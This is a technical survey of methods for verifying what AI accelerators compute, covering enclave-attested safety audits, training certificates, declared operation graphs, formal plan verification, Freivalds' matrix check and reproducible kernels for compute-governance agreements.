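*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) applies attestation to safety tests. A model's developer and an auditor each send encrypted files to an enclave, so neither has to show them to the other. The enclave runs the auditor's tests on the model and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model, test code, test data and result. Another enclave can later serve the model to users. It checks that the weights match the audited hash and, for each answer, signs a statement linking the model, audit result, prompt and reply.

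Their prototype ran an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. The paper gives the cost as 21.7 times that of the GPU, but its price table lists $5.80 against $0.12 per 100,000 tokens, which is about 48 times. The 21.7 figure matches the price of the same processors without the enclave. The team expected a version on GPUs with confidential computing to cut the overhead to as little as fivefold.

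A user of this system has good evidence that one answer came from the audited model. The evidence does not cover how the developer trained the model or what the developer's other machines are doing. Users also have to trust the hardware vendor, which is Amazon for the prototype. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating each step on several vendors' hardware so that each party can rely on the vendor it trusts, but a break in any one vendor's hardware could leak the model or the test data.

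AICert applies the idea to training. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes it as a joint project of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and Mithril Security, a start-up. AICert uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the component that holds the measured-boot registers on ordinary servers. According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, the system records the software stack at start-up and puts hashes of the inputs in one register. It then runs the fine-tuning tool Axolotl, puts hashes of the resulting weights in another register, and asks the cloud provider for a signed copy of all the registers.

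The certificate ties a set of weights to a base model, a configuration and a data set. Mithril Security states that someone must still check the content of the code and data separately. The certificate's figure for computing power is weaker evidence than its hashes because, as Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* explains, it is whatever the training software reports. *AIBoMGen* (2026), a newer training platform, is meant to reduce this reliance on the training code's own reports by observing the training independently.

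Some claims for AICert go further than its design supports. Aguirre and Millet write that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no back doors, but they also list detecting poisoned data and models as future work. Mithril Security's *AICert v1.0* announcement claims that developers can prove they did not train a model on copyrighted data, but the certificate covers only fine-tuning, and a base model's hash does not reveal what went into its original training. As of 2024, the proof of concept worked only with publicly available data, and no third party had audited it.

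EQTY Lab, another start-up, makes the broadest claim. It advertises that Verifiable Compute produces a tamperproof record of every data object and all code used in training and inference. In *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, the company's Tina Morrison describes a chain of hashes that records which data and code a job used, where it ran and who ran it. She says this adds about 10% computing overhead, and she demonstrated it on MindEye 2, a brain-imaging model. Such a record would let an auditor trace the reported steps without seeing the underlying data. But a complete record would also require detecting any kernel that the workflow never reported, and Morrison does not explain how the system would do this.

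Hashing an input also detects only changes made after that point. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes an enclave that scores grant applications with a language model. Software outside the enclave first strips hidden text from each application and logs hashes of the application before and after. The attestation does not cover this clean-up, so an auditor would have to repeat the clean-up on the original file to find out whether someone had removed a paragraph.

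Attesting a narrow program can be enough for a customer checking one answer or a regulator confirming that a particular test took place. It is much less practical for a frontier developer's whole fleet, because every accelerator would have to run an approved program all the time, or the operator would need another way to account for the remaining computation. Developers also change their training code often. Each new version would need a review, which would expose some of the company's most valuable code to the reviewer.

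Another option is to leave the workload general and have trusted system software monitor it. In the on-chip scheme of Baker and colleagues, the operator declares whether a job is training or inference and where in memory its weights and data will be. The system software checks this declaration against the code and data as the job runs. Even with full access to the kernels and memory, the verifier would have to recognise a workload that the operator may have disguised, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

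### What a meaningful claim has to cover

Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four subgoals: 1A (the declared uses are accurate), 1B (the declared uses have the properties the rules require), 2A (known clusters have no large undeclared uses) and 2B (there are no undeclared clusters).

These subgoals divide the job by the ways an operator could break the rules. For a claim about known accelerators, it is also useful to divide it by the kinds of evidence the verifier needs:

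| Requirement | What it means for the declared day | Closest subgoal |
|---|---|---|
| Execution | The accelerators carried out the listed operations | 1A |
| Data | They used M's weights and real users' prompts | 1A, and 1B if the rule concerns what the data contains |
| Completeness | They did no other substantial work | 2A |
| Trusted observation | The recording device saw the relevant activity, and neither side could corrupt it or use it to steal secrets | None; all four need trustworthy evidence |
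| Relevance to the rule | The established facts answer the question the rule asks | Partly 1B |

Execution and data both fall under 1A, but a verifier can establish one without the other. By repeating a matrix multiplication, the verifier can confirm that the answer is correct for the given inputs, even if those inputs were never part of M.

Completeness depends on how much undeclared work the rule tolerates. Baker and colleagues note that an operator could misdescribe just under the reportable amount of declared work and also omit just under the reportable amount of other work, which together could make up a large violation. They suggest setting the threshold for each category at half the overall limit.

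Subgoal 1B doesn't cover relevance because it starts from a rule that someone has already turned into a technical test. Baker and colleagues leave open whether a test such as "trained with fewer than X operations" would address the danger that led to the rule. Bicakci similarly writes that, for grant applications, attestation can show that the approved model scored the unaltered application, but not that the score was fair.

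## Declaring a workload as a graph of operations

A verifier cannot check a declaration such as "served model M for 24 hours" against what a chip computed. Petrie and Aarne propose that the operator instead declare each operation in the work and the data it used, which they call compute graph declaration. Each entry describes either an atomic operation on blocks of memory, such as one matrix multiplication, or a transfer of a block, sometimes between machines. Together the entries form an operation graph, which records how each block of data was produced from earlier ones. In compute-graph attestation, a trusted device checks this graph against what the accelerators executed and signs the result.

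An operation graph shows where each block came from and how the workload used it, which a list of kernel hashes does not. A verifier can therefore use the graph to tell serving from fine-tuning.

In the proposed design, the host or the accelerator sends the declaration to a guarantee processor, an auditable processor beside the accelerator. Each entry specifies the operation, its inputs and outputs, their dimensions and their number format. It doesn't have to describe how a kernel divides the work among its threads, so the description language can be simpler than a programming language. Operators could describe their operations in general-purpose code such as C, but then the checking device would have to handle code written by the party it is checking. Alternatively, they could choose from a fixed library of operations that the device can check. Petrie and Aarne think a fairly small library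 might be enough, because accelerators are specialised. Google's TPUs, for example, mainly support operations on blocks of numbers, ordinary arithmetic and a few functions such as exponentials.

### One linear layer, in serving and in training

The layer from the earlier example multiplies a block X of 4,096 tokens by an 8,192 × 8,192 block of weights W. A program reuses the same memory addresses for new data many times a second, so an address doesn't reliably identify a block. The tables below identify blocks by their hashes instead, using invented values cut to four characters. Petrie and Aarne don't prescribe a format, so the tables show just one possible format.

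Serving one batch takes four entries:

| Entry | Operation | Inputs | Output and shape | Output hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Load from storage | File of M's weights | W, 8,192 × 8,192 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Receive from previous layer | Activations | X, 4,096 × 8,192 | a93f |
| 3 | Matrix multiplication | a93f, 7c1e | Y = XW, 4,096 × 8,192 | 20bd |
| 4 | Send to next layer | 20bd | None | None |

A training step has the same four entries and then five more:

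| Entry | Operation | Inputs | Output and shape | Output hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Receive from next layer | Gradients | G, 4,096 × 8,192 | e58a |
| 6 | Matrix multiplication, second input transposed | e58a, 7c1e | GWᵀ, 4,096 × 8,192 | 61d4 |
| 7 | Matrix multiplication, first input transposed | a93f, e58a | XᵀG, 8,192 × 8,192 | b07c |
| 8 | Scaled subtraction, step size η | 7c1e, b07c | New W, 8,192 × 8,192 | 3f92 |
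| 9 | Send to previous layer | 61d4 | None | None |

While the operator is only serving, W is an output once, when the host loads it, and an input from then on. Each new batch adds entries like 2 to 4 with new hashes for X and Y, but the weights' hash stays 7c1e, and the verifier can compare it with the hash of M's weights. In training, entry 8 produces a new block of weights with hash 3f92, which the next batch uses in place of the block with hash 7c1e.

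An operator could still store a transposed copy of W so that entry 6 looks like an ordinary forward pass, but the graph would then need an entry for the copy, and entries 7 and 8 would remain. The evidence of training is the path from entry 7 through entry 8 into weights that later batches use. Entry 7 alone doesn't prove training, because attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another, also multiplies two blocks that both depend on the input. To hide the path, the operator has to omit or falsify entries.

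### Declaring before or during the work

In a static declaration, the operator submits the whole graph before the work starts, so the guarantee processor can test it against the rules first and then check that the accelerators execute it. In a dynamic declaration, the operator declares each operation as the accelerator performs it. The guarantee processor checks and logs each operation and periodically tests the growing graph against the rules, so it may discover a violation only once the violation is under way.

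PyTorch and CUDA can already capture static graphs, and Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting them. Park and Lin (2023) built something close to a static declaration for mobile GPUs. Their cloud server runs the GPU software for a workload once, while the GPU itself sits in a protected environment on the client's device. The server logs every interaction between the CPU and GPU. The client downloads this recording and replays it to run the workload again without contacting the cloud. A verifier could inspect the recording before the first replay.

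A static declaration works when the data doesn't affect which operations run. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a fixed number of inference steps with a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. Ordinary serving doesn't quite fit, because an answer ends when the model generates an end marker, so nobody knows beforehand how many forward passes a request will take. The server also groups requests as they arrive. Hardware failures, which caused most of the unexpected interruptions to Meta's Llama 3 run, are just as hard to declare in advance.

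Mixture-of-experts models are harder to declare. Some of their layers contain many smaller networks, called experts, and a router that scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. The values in X therefore determine which rows of X are multiplied by which weights. They also affect the network traffic when the experts are on different machines. A standard static graph cannot describe this in advance. A developer could fix all the shapes by reserving a set number of places for each expert and filling the unused ones with zeros, but the padding wastes compute, and tokens beyond an expert's limit have to skip that expert.

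The operator could also combine the two kinds of declaration by declaring the graph of one forward pass statically and then logging each pass dynamically, with its batch size, data hashes and any routing choices.

### Rice's theorem and finished logs

Rice's theorem limits how far a verifier can rely on analysing the operator's program before it runs instead of logging the run. For any property of what programs compute, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property, unless all programs have it or none do.

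To see why, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever update M's weights. Take any program P that never updates them, and write a second program that runs P and then updates the weights. The second program updates the weights only if P finishes, so the checker could also tell whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for all programs.

Petrie and Aarne say it is unclear how relevant these limits are to accelerator workloads. They probably matter little to a verifier under an agreement, because the theorem concerns a checker that must handle every program, and this verifier can refuse any program it fails to analyse. A static graph without loops or branches always finishes, and a checker can trace every path through it. Requiring such graphs would stop operators from running anything that doesn't fit one, including mixture-of-experts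 models with ordinary routing.

Dynamic logging avoids the difficulty in another way. When a program reaches a branch, the log lists only the operations on the side the program takes, so the device that checks the log doesn't need the branch condition or a prediction of its result. A finished log is finite, so the device can determine whether any operation changed M's weights by reading every entry. But a log covers only the past, so it can establish that nobody trained M on these accelerators today but can't establish that the program never would.

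### From the graph to the kernels

The graph for the linear layer describes mathematics, and the accelerators run kernels. Compilers and training frameworks change a good deal between the two.

- They may fuse operations, so that one kernel multiplies X by W and also does the simpler arithmetic that follows. Y then never reaches the accelerator's main memory, and the verifier has no block to compare with the hash 20bd.
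- They may split an operation. With tensor parallelism across eight GPUs, each GPU holds an eighth of W, and none holds a block whose hash is 7c1e.
- They may reorder additions. Accelerators round as they go, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of Y, and with them its hash.

The rounding differences also build up during training. *AutoParallel* (2026) describes a tool that automatically divides PyTorch training jobs among GPUs. The paper compares two 1,000-step training runs of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on 32 GPUs, one using the tool and the other an existing trainer. Both runs used the same starting weights and data. Over the last 100 steps, their losses differed by 0.80% on average. Changing only the division of work within the existing trainer produced almost the same difference, 0.82%. An honest operator's loss could therefore differ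 from the declared loss by this much just because the work was divided differently among the GPUs.

*TrainVerify* (Lu, Miao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the rounding problem by trying to prove that two graphs are mathematically equivalent, meaning that they give the same outputs for every possible input. The first, the logical graph, describes the model as if it ran on one enormous device. The second, the execution plan, divides the same work among many GPUs and adds the communication between them.

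Their worked example is the backward pass of a linear layer on four GPUs. GPUs 0 and 1 handle one half of the batch, and GPUs 2 and 3 the other. Within each pair, the GPUs split the multiplication, so each has only a partial result. Let r₂ and r₃ be the partial results on GPUs 2 and 3. For the second half of the batch, the plan has to satisfy

gradient for the inputs = r₂ + r₃

and both GPUs must end up with the sum. If a bug leaves out the addition, or adds the results from all four GPUs, the equation fails. The training run may continue without any error message, but with wrong gradients.

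The software traces both versions of the program. PyTorch's tracing captures only the forward pass, so the software reconstructs the backward pass and the optimiser update. It then replaces the numbers with symbols and gives the resulting equations to Z3, an automated theorem prover. The symbols represent exact real numbers, so the comparison ignores rounding.

A frontier model would produce far too many equations for this to work directly, so Lu and colleagues cut both graphs at matching blocks and have Z3 check the pieces separately and in parallel. They also shrink the blocks by using small matrices in place of large ones, which works because matrix multiplication applies the same formula to every number in its output. The dimension being summed over must have a length of at least 2, because a length of 1 would leave no addition to check. They prove that a result for the small blocks also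 holds for the full-size ones.

Lu and colleagues used TrainVerify to verify plans for Llama 3 models of up to 405 billion weights and DeepSeek-V3 models of up to 671 billion. Small and medium models took minutes to hours, and the largest took up to half a day. *Verifying Computational Graphs in Production-Grade Distributed Machine Learning Frameworks* (2025) presents a much faster tool, Scalify, which handles each divided block as a unit instead of number by number. It checked the 405-billion-weight Llama in 2 minutes 37 seconds on a six-core processor. The Scalify team writes that TrainVerify needs days for this model, which conflicts with the half day Lu and colleagues report. Scalify's tests used only inference graphs, which have no backward pass, so the two tools' times aren't directly comparable.

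At these speeds, a verifier could check every new training plan. But both tools were built to catch honest mistakes. Lu and colleagues counted 79 bugs of this kind in the records of three training systems. Both tools rely on the logical graph being correct and on the machines carrying out the plan once it is fixed. Developers checking their own work can reasonably assume this, but a verifier can't, because an operator could submit a serving program, pass the check, and then run something else.

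The software also relies on the training framework to match blocks in the plan to blocks in the model. Users can set it to ignore deliberate approximations, such as DeepSeek-V3 routing only to a subset of machines, so a verifier would want to control that setting.

Some developers test whether the real run matches the declared plan. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) describes a training system that runs one step in a validation mode that follows the plan, runs it again in production mode, and compares the gradients. Its developers call this an engineering check, not a complete proof. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) similarly says that comparison tests in general provide empirical but not formal evidence of equivalence. Testing one step also doesn't prevent an operator from behaving differently on the next.

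TrainVerify doesn't examine the kernels themselves. Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Honeycomb*, do, although for another purpose: they want programs that distrust each other to share a GPU safely. Their validator reads a kernel's machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. It works out the paths the code can take and writes each memory address as a formula. For a kernel that fills an array with four-byte numbers, the formula is

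address = start + 4 × (256 × block number + thread number)

where a block is a group of 256 threads. With 128 blocks, every write must fall within 131,072 bytes of the starting address. If that range lies inside the program's own memory, the kernel passes. A security monitor then intercepts each launch, allows only kernels that have passed, and confirms that the arguments stay within the limits the validator assumed. For a matrix multiplication, this takes 41 comparisons and about 0.04 microseconds.

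The validator cannot set limits on an address that depends on data in memory, as in a[b[i]], so developers have to add a check to those kernels. The team tested 149 kernels from 23 programs on an AMD GPU. The largest had 11,297 instructions, and each kernel took at most about 30 milliseconds to validate. Validating all the kernels of NanoGPT, a small program for training language models, took 162 milliseconds. The complete system slowed the language model BERT by about 2% and NanoGPT by almost nothing.

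Honeycomb establishes which memory a kernel can reach, but not what the kernel computes. A kernel that added two matrices when it should have multiplied them would pass. Honeycomb also distinguishes only four regions of memory. The connections in an operation graph consist of reads and writes, so a finer version of the same analysis might confirm that a kernel declared to read X and W and write Y touches no other block. Moving Honeycomb to NVIDIA's chips would be difficult, because NVIDIA publishes a full specification of PTX but not of the machine code it compiles to.

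Even combined, these methods don't show that a kernel labelled "matrix multiplication" multiplies matrices. A verifier could review kernels one at a time and approve their hashes. This might be manageable for a stable workload. NanoGPT, for example, has about 70 kernels (Mai and colleagues report 73 in their text and 67 in a table). Petrie and Aarne want tools that translate kernels into graph entries automatically. If the verifier trusts the accelerator to execute the kernels it receives, the translated kernels can serve as the record of what it computed. Otherwise, someone has to recompute samples of the results.

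### How large the log would be

Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that an accelerator processes 10 kernels a second and that each kernel takes 1 kilobyte to describe. One accelerator would add 10 kilobytes a second to the log, and 100,000 accelerators working on one job would add 1 gigabyte a second.

The rate of 10 kernels a second looks far too low. At that rate, each kernel would take a tenth of a second, long enough for an H100 at full speed to do about 10^14 operations. That is enough to multiply two square matrices with about 37,000 rows each, and kernels in language models are usually much smaller. The multiplication in the linear layer takes about 5.5 × 10^11 operations, or 0.56 milliseconds at full speed, so a chip that did nothing else would run about 1,800 of these kernels a second.

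Decode can run even more kernels per second. If the 70-billion-weight model from the earlier example has 80 layers and each layer needs ten kernels, one forward pass takes 800 kernels. At 21 milliseconds a pass, each of the two GPUs runs about 38,000 kernels a second.

Measured launch times allow rates of this size. Mai and colleagues launched an empty kernel a million times and found an average delay of 13.15 microseconds on ordinary Linux and 25.06 under Honeycomb. A program that waits for each launch before starting the next could therefore launch about 76,000 kernels a second on ordinary Linux and 40,000 under Honeycomb. These figures are a rough ceiling for one AMD card rather than measurements of a real AI workload. NVIDIA's chips may exceed them, because CUDA graphs let a program launch many kernels with one request.

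With 1 kilobyte per kernel, the estimates become:

| Kernels per second | Basis | Log per accelerator | Log for 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Petrie and Aarne's assumption | 10 KB/s | 1 GB/s |
| 1,800 | Multiplications from the linear layer, one after another | 1.8 MB/s | 180 GB/s |
| 38,000 | Decode with 800 kernels per pass | 38 MB/s | 3.8 TB/s |
| 76,000 | Empty kernels on Linux | 76 MB/s | 7.6 TB/s |

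Petrie and Aarne conclude that, even at their own rate, a device could not keep a copy of the whole graph for a very large job, because a million accelerators would produce 10 gigabytes a second, more than a solid-state drive can write. They propose splitting the analysis of the graph across the devices, perhaps each time the operator saves a copy of the weights. For some rules, devices could also keep a running summary, such as a tally of the operations behind each result. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) expect devices to combine their detailed local claims into a broader one, for example that training a model took fewer than X operations, without revealing the exact number.

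The higher rates make even a local log hard to store. Petrie and Aarne want each guarantee processor to hold months of logs. Ninety days of logs take up about 78 gigabytes at 10 kernels per second and about 295 terabytes at 38,000 kernels per second.

However, most of those entries would be repeats. In decode, the same 800 kernels run in the same order for every pass, about 48 times a second. The operator could store their descriptions once, in 800 kilobytes, and then log each pass in about 100 bytes: a reference to the stored list, the time, the batch size, and hashes of the pass's input and output. That is 4.8 kilobytes a second for each accelerator, or about 0.5 gigabytes a second for 100,000 accelerators. Petrie and Aarne's total may therefore be about right for a repetitive workload, even though their kernel rate is not. An operation outside the usual sequence would need its own entry,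 which would also make it easier for the verifier to find.

Hashes limit how much the log can be compressed, because they look random and no compression method can shorten them. If the log needs a 32-byte hash of every kernel's output, an accelerator running 38,000 kernels a second adds 1.2 megabytes of hashes a second, and 100,000 accelerators add about 120 gigabytes a second. The operator could combine all the hashes from one pass into a single hash. But to check one kernel later, the verifier would need the individual hashes, so the operator would have to store them or repeat the pass exactly.

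Routing choices don't compress well either. A model with 60 mixture-of-experts layers that sends each token to 8 of 256 experts makes 480 choices per token, at one byte each. A training batch of a million tokens therefore adds 480 megabytes to the log, which is manageable when split across thousands of accelerators. A research cluster that runs many short, varied experiments would need larger logs than a serving fleet because its workloads would repeat less.

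### Three alternatives to a declared graph

Petrie and Aarne compare graph declaration with manual audits, automatic scanning and restricted access to the hardware.

For an audit, the system keeps detailed logs and memory hashes, which people examine afterwards. This is fairly simple to build and may suit a domestic regulator that the operator is willing to trust with its code. Skilled engineers would need a lot of time to check that nobody had subtly designed a workload to hide a violation, especially if every developer used a different architecture. The main objection is how much these engineers would see. To limit this, regulators could receive the logs only after a delay, when the secrets in them had lost some value, or the operator could keep the logs locally and open them only after an incident. Both options would delay the discovery of violations.

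Automatic scanning requires no input from the developer. Software classifies the workload from signs such as power consumption, memory use and the pattern of communication between accelerators. Because it looks for typical patterns rather than exact operations, it will sometimes flag permitted work, which the developer may then have to reveal to clear itself. It will also miss some violations. An operator with a copy of the classifier could keep changing a forbidden workload until it passed. Keeping the classifier secret would make this harder, but Petrie and Aarne doubt that anyone could hide it from a state, and some agreements would require an open method anyway.

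The verifier could run improved classifiers on old logs, which gives an operator who fears later discovery more reason to be careful. Petrie and Aarne also suggest that a language model running locally could read the kernel logs and look for disguised work without sending any data out. Developing and testing the classifiers would require a collection of permitted and forbidden workloads.

Under restricted access, operators can reach the accelerators only through a framework with a limited set of functions. The framework might accept only static graphs, which would rule out loops that depend on data, or it might require developers to enter the size of their model before it runs. Like an attested program with a single purpose, this avoids false alarms and makes checking much easier. But developers have to fit their work to the framework, and someone has to support it on several kinds of hardware.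 Adapting PyTorch would save effort, but its developers did not write it as a security barrier, so it could contain ways around the restrictions.

The four approaches can overlap. A framework could produce the graph automatically, and a scanner could look for workloads whose power use doesn't fit their declared operations. Petrie and Aarne recommend that an ambitious research effort focus on dynamic graph logging. They expect it to reveal less than an audit, be harder to evade than a classifier, and give developers more freedom than a restricted framework. They recommend the other methods for faster deployment.

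### The work needed to build it

Petrie and Aarne estimate the effort for two projects:

| Project | Part | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate graph | Description language and system for checking operations | About 20 |
| Accurate graph | Tools that translate kernels into the language | About 4 |
| Automatic checks on the graph | Basic properties, such as the number of linked accelerators or operations | 4 |
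| Automatic checks on the graph | More complex properties, such as whether reinforcement learning took place | 10 or more |

The total is about 38 person-years, excluding the guarantee processor and its secure enclosure. They propose a budget of $10 million to $100 million for the complete system. In April 2025 they thought the system could be deployed within two to four years if it proved easy to fit to existing hardware. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for new accelerators.

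Four person-years seems optimistic for the translation tools. Mai and colleagues wrote about 32,000 lines of code for a prototype that supports a single GPU model, and their validator determines only which memory a kernel can reach. They also had to rewrite some kernels because the validator could not interpret their optimised code. A translator would have to identify what each kernel computes and be updated for new chips and compilers.

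Petrie and Aarne propose starting the graph project by running typical workloads on several types of accelerator and logging exactly when each kernel starts and finishes and when the contents of memory change. These measurements would replace the assumed rate of 10 kernels a second and show whether a guarantee processor can check a block before the next kernel overwrites it. Accelerators often run several operations at once, and a badly timed check could miss a change or force the developer to run fewer operations at once.

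## Checking that a declared operation was carried out

An operator could invent any entry in an operation graph. In the serving example, entry 3 lists the block with hash 20bd as the product of the blocks with hashes a93f and 7c1e. An operator that skipped the multiplication could fill a block with plausible numbers and log that block's hash instead. For cases where the verifier doesn't trust the accelerator to follow its kernels, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the guarantee processor recompute a random portion of each result and compare it with the accelerator's version.

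The guarantee processor rarely has to repeat a whole operation. Each number in Y = XW depends on one row of X and one column of W, so checking it takes about 16,000 FLOPs, compared with 5.5 × 10^11 for the full product. If the operator made up the whole block, checking almost any number in it would reveal this. The verifier has to choose the number at random, and only after the operator has handed over its hashes. Otherwise the operator could compute just the numbers that the verifier was going to check.

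### The chance of catching a false record

Suppose that a fraction p of the operator's records are false. A record picked at random is true with probability 1 − p, and k records picked independently are all true with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 0.1% of the records are false and the verifier checks 3,200 of them. The probability that all the checked records are true is 0.999^3,200 ≈ 0.04, so the verifier has about a 96% chance of catching the operator. This chance doesn't depend on the total number of records, so 3,200 checks work as well for a year of records as for a day. If a fraction p of the records is false, about 3/p checks give a 95% chance of detection and about 4.6/p give 99%.

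Repeating 3,200 multiplications the size of the linear layer takes about 1.8 × 10^15 FLOPs, or less than two seconds on an H100 at full speed. Obtaining the data for the check is harder. At two bytes per number, X, W and Y take up about 270 megabytes, and the program soon overwrites X and Y, so the guarantee processor must check them immediately unless the operator stores them or can reproduce them later. Petrie and Aarne also expect problems if a result depends on something inside the accelerator that the guarantee processor can't read.

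Sampling is a poor way to find a single false operation. In the earlier decode example, each accelerator ran about 38,000 kernels a second, or 3.3 billion a day. If one of them is false, 3,200 random checks have about a one in a million chance of finding it, and an even chance would require rechecking half the day's kernels. Missing one kernel is negligible under a rule about the amount of computing, but it matters a great deal if the false entry is an optimiser update that swaps in weights from an undeclared training run, because every later operation on those weights could then be recorded truthfully. A sensible verifier would therefore sample the repetitive entries but check every entry that loads or changes weights.

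### Freivalds' test for matrix products

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic, and there is a much cheaper way to check it than repeating it. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described the method in the 1970s. The verifier picks a column r of random zeros and ones and checks whether

X(Wr) = Yr

If Y really is XW, the two sides are always equal. The verifier never multiplies two matrices together, only a matrix by a column.

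Take a small example:

- X has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4).
- W has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8).
- The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the operator reports 51 in place of 50.

With r = (1, 1), Wr is (11, 15) and X(Wr) is (41, 93). For the reported Y, Yr is (41, 94), so the verifier detects the error. With r = (1, 0), X(Wr) and Yr are both (19, 43), and the verifier misses the error because it is in the second column, which this r multiplies by zero. Of the four possible choices of r, the two with a 1 in the second place reveal the error.

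A false product fails the test for at least half of the choices of r. If Y is wrong somewhere in column j, changing the j-th entry of r from 0 to 1 changes the difference between the two sides, so at most one of the two versions of r can make them equal. Each independent test therefore misses a false product at most half the time, and the chance that 20 tests all miss it is less than one in a million.

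For two n × n matrices, one test takes about 6n² FLOPs, while the full multiplication takes 2n³. For the linear layer, one test takes 2.7 × 10^8 FLOPs, which is 1/2,048 of what the full multiplication takes, so 20 tests take about 1%. The saving in time is smaller, because the verifier still has to read all three matrices. Reading 270 megabytes from an H100's memory takes about 80 microseconds, compared with 560 microseconds for the multiplication. A separate device with a slower connection to that memory would take longer.

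Freivalds' test saves no computation when X has only one row, as it does when an accelerator generates one user's next token, because computing Wr takes as many operations as multiplying X by W. But the weights don't change during serving, so the verifier can compute Wr once and reuse it. Each check then takes about 33,000 FLOPs instead of 134 million. The verifier must keep r secret, since an operator that knew r could easily construct a false Y that passes.

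The test also assumes exact arithmetic. Accelerators round their results, so the two sides will usually differ slightly even if the operator is honest.

### Why honest machines disagree

Suppose a computer keeps only three digits of each number and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Accelerators keep more digits but round in the same way.

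Each number in Y is a sum of 8,192 products. A kernel may split this sum among many threads and then add the partial sums. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the split can depend on the batch size, the number of requests the server is processing together. A user who sends the same prompt twice may therefore get different answers because other people were using the service. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab as saying this is the main reason hosted models give inconsistent answers.

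*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists further causes, including the type of GPU, the version of CUDA and the choice of kernels. It also cites a test by Thinking Machines in which a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights received the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different answers, although the software always chose the highest-scoring token. When two tokens have nearly the same score, a rounding difference can decide which one is chosen, and the model then continues from different text.

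Comparing hashes doesn't work on ordinary systems because rounding varies with the order of additions, so an honest operator would constantly fail. A dishonest operator could also blame rounding for a false result. The verifier can either require the operator to add numbers in a fixed order or accept small differences in the results.

### Fixing the order of additions

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) takes the stricter approach with a library called RepOps. RepOps computes the entries of a matrix product in parallel but adds up the terms of each entry in a fixed order, so different GPUs should produce results that are identical down to the last bit.

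This makes the GPU slower because it can't split up the sums. The team's introduction puts the extra time for large matrix multiplications at less than 30%, but the benchmarks show about 35% on one GPU and 60–70% on another. For complete models on A100 GPUs, inference took 58% longer with a 1-billion-weight Llama and 98% longer with an 8-billion-weight one. Training the smaller model took 67% longer on A100s and 374% longer on an older GPU with less memory.

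RepOps also supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU. The 32-bit restriction could slow a job more than the fixed order of operations does. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) gives an A100's peak speed as 19.5 trillion operations a second in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and 312 trillion in 16-bit, so a 16-bit job moved to 32-bit could lose most of its speed before RepOps added any overhead. Every frontier training run needs multiple GPUs, but Arun and colleagues leave support for them to future work.

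Verde uses these reproducible results to settle disputes. A client gives the same training job to two companies. If their final hashes differ, a referee with little computing power finds out which one is wrong:

1. Both companies send hashes of their saved states, and the referee finds the first interval where the hashes diverge. The companies rerun that interval and save more states, until the referee has narrowed the dispute to one training step.
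2. Each company sends hashes for every operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation where they disagree.
3. If the companies disagree about which operation to perform or which inputs to use, the referee checks the declared graph and the earlier hashes. If they agree on these but report different outputs, the referee repeats the one operation.

With 20 saved states at each level, the companies rerun less than 6% of the job during a dispute. The referee needs about a hundredth of the resources required to run the model.

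The client gets the right result if at least one company is honest. This works well in a market with many suppliers, but an operator under an agreement would be unlikely to give its training job to a rival. A verification facility that both sides trusted could act as the second company for a sample of the work. It would need its own accelerators and access to the operator's data, with some arrangement to keep the data secret.

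Thinking Machines takes a narrower approach with its batch-invariant kernels, which split each sum the same way whatever the batch size. According to LMSYS, they replace the usual kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation. Willison reports that Thinking Machines used them to run an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model deterministically in vLLM, a popular serving program. LMSYS has since built them into SGLang, another serving program. Karvonen and colleagues point out that the results match only if the model, software and type of chip stay the same. An agreement could require the verifier to use the same chips and software as the operator, so these kernels are a realistic option for declared inference. Checking is then simple, because any difference indicates an error or a false record.

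### Accepting small differences

Other methods let the operator keep its usual kernels. *TOPLOC* (2025) has the operator record a short fingerprint of the model's internal values as it generates text. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it contains the positions and sizes of the 128 largest activations in the last hidden layer. The fingerprint takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier later runs the model on the same text and compares fingerprints. *TOPLOC* claims to have detected changes to the model, prompt or number format with 100% accuracy and no false alarms.

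The check is much faster than the original work because the verifier already has the finished answer and can process all its tokens together, as in prefill, instead of generating them one at a time. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a reasoning model trained with the help of untrusted computers around the world, whose owners were rewarded for honest work and penalized for false work. Validators could check TOPLOC fingerprints up to 100 times faster than those computers generated the answers, and could save more time by checking only a random selection of batches.

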